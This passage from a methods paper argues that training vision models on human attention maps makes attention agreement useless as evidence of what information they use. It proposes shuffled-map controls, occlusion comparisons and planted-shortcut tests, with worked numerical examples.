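When a model attends where people do without being trained to, one possible reason is that it uses the same information they do. If the model was trained on human attention maps, the match could also come from that training, whatever information the model uses. Attention can be trained to look acceptable while the model still uses other inputs.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. In the invented case from the first section, with pass rates of 80 per cent for models that shared information with people and 60 per cent for the rest, a pass raised the probability of shared information from 50 to 57 per cent. If training on human maps raised the pass rates to 95 and 90 per cent, the result would be

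$$P(\text{shared} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.51$$

When a model is trained to match human attention, its agreement score is no longer an independent check on what information it uses. Testing on new photos rules out memorised maps, but a model can learn to predict where people look in any photo and still base its answers on other information. The same applies when gradients are the training target, so Shrestha and colleagues' grounding measure can't show what information HINT used.

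Training may still have made the model use more of the information that people use, but the evidence has to come from a measurement that training did not target.

### Controls that would show a change in use

The most useful comparison is between two models that differ only in whether their human maps belong to the right images. Model $M_1$ trains on the correct maps and model $M_0$ on shuffled ones, with the same penalty and the same amount of training. A researcher then hides the region people marked, $h$, and another region of equal size, $o$, in new photos. If $\Delta(M, r)$ is the drop in model $M$'s accuracy when region $r$ is hidden, the effect of the correct maps is

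$$G = \big[\Delta(M_1, h) - \Delta(M_1, o)\big] - \big[\Delta(M_0, h) - \Delta(M_0, o)\big]$$

Suppose hiding the marked region lowers $M_1$'s score by 40 points and hiding the other region lowers it by 8, while the drops for $M_0$ are 25 and 9. Then $G$ is 32 − 16, or 16 points, and the correct maps have made the model depend more on what people marked. If agreement rises but $G$ stays near zero, there is no evidence that training changed anything beyond the model's own map. To avoid the problem in the *CAMAL* comparison, the test must hide the same regions from both models and choose those regions from human maps, not the models' own.

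Hiding a region can fail to reveal that a model uses it if the same evidence is available elsewhere. A second test should therefore use a planted shortcut, such as the coloured square in Bang and colleagues' experiment, with the colours scrambled in the test photos. If training on human maps makes the model rely less on the square, $M_1$ should lose less accuracy than $M_0$. Shrestha and colleagues similarly recommend using artificial datasets in which the relevant region is known for every question, and reporting accuracy on both training and test data. Testing with the original colours as well would show whether a model had stopped using the shortcut or had just become worse at everything.

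Researchers should sometimes plant the cue inside the region that people mark, for example by using training photos in which every racket has a red frame. A penalty on where the model attends would not discourage it from using such a cue, so researchers would have to alter the cue to find out whether the model relies on it.
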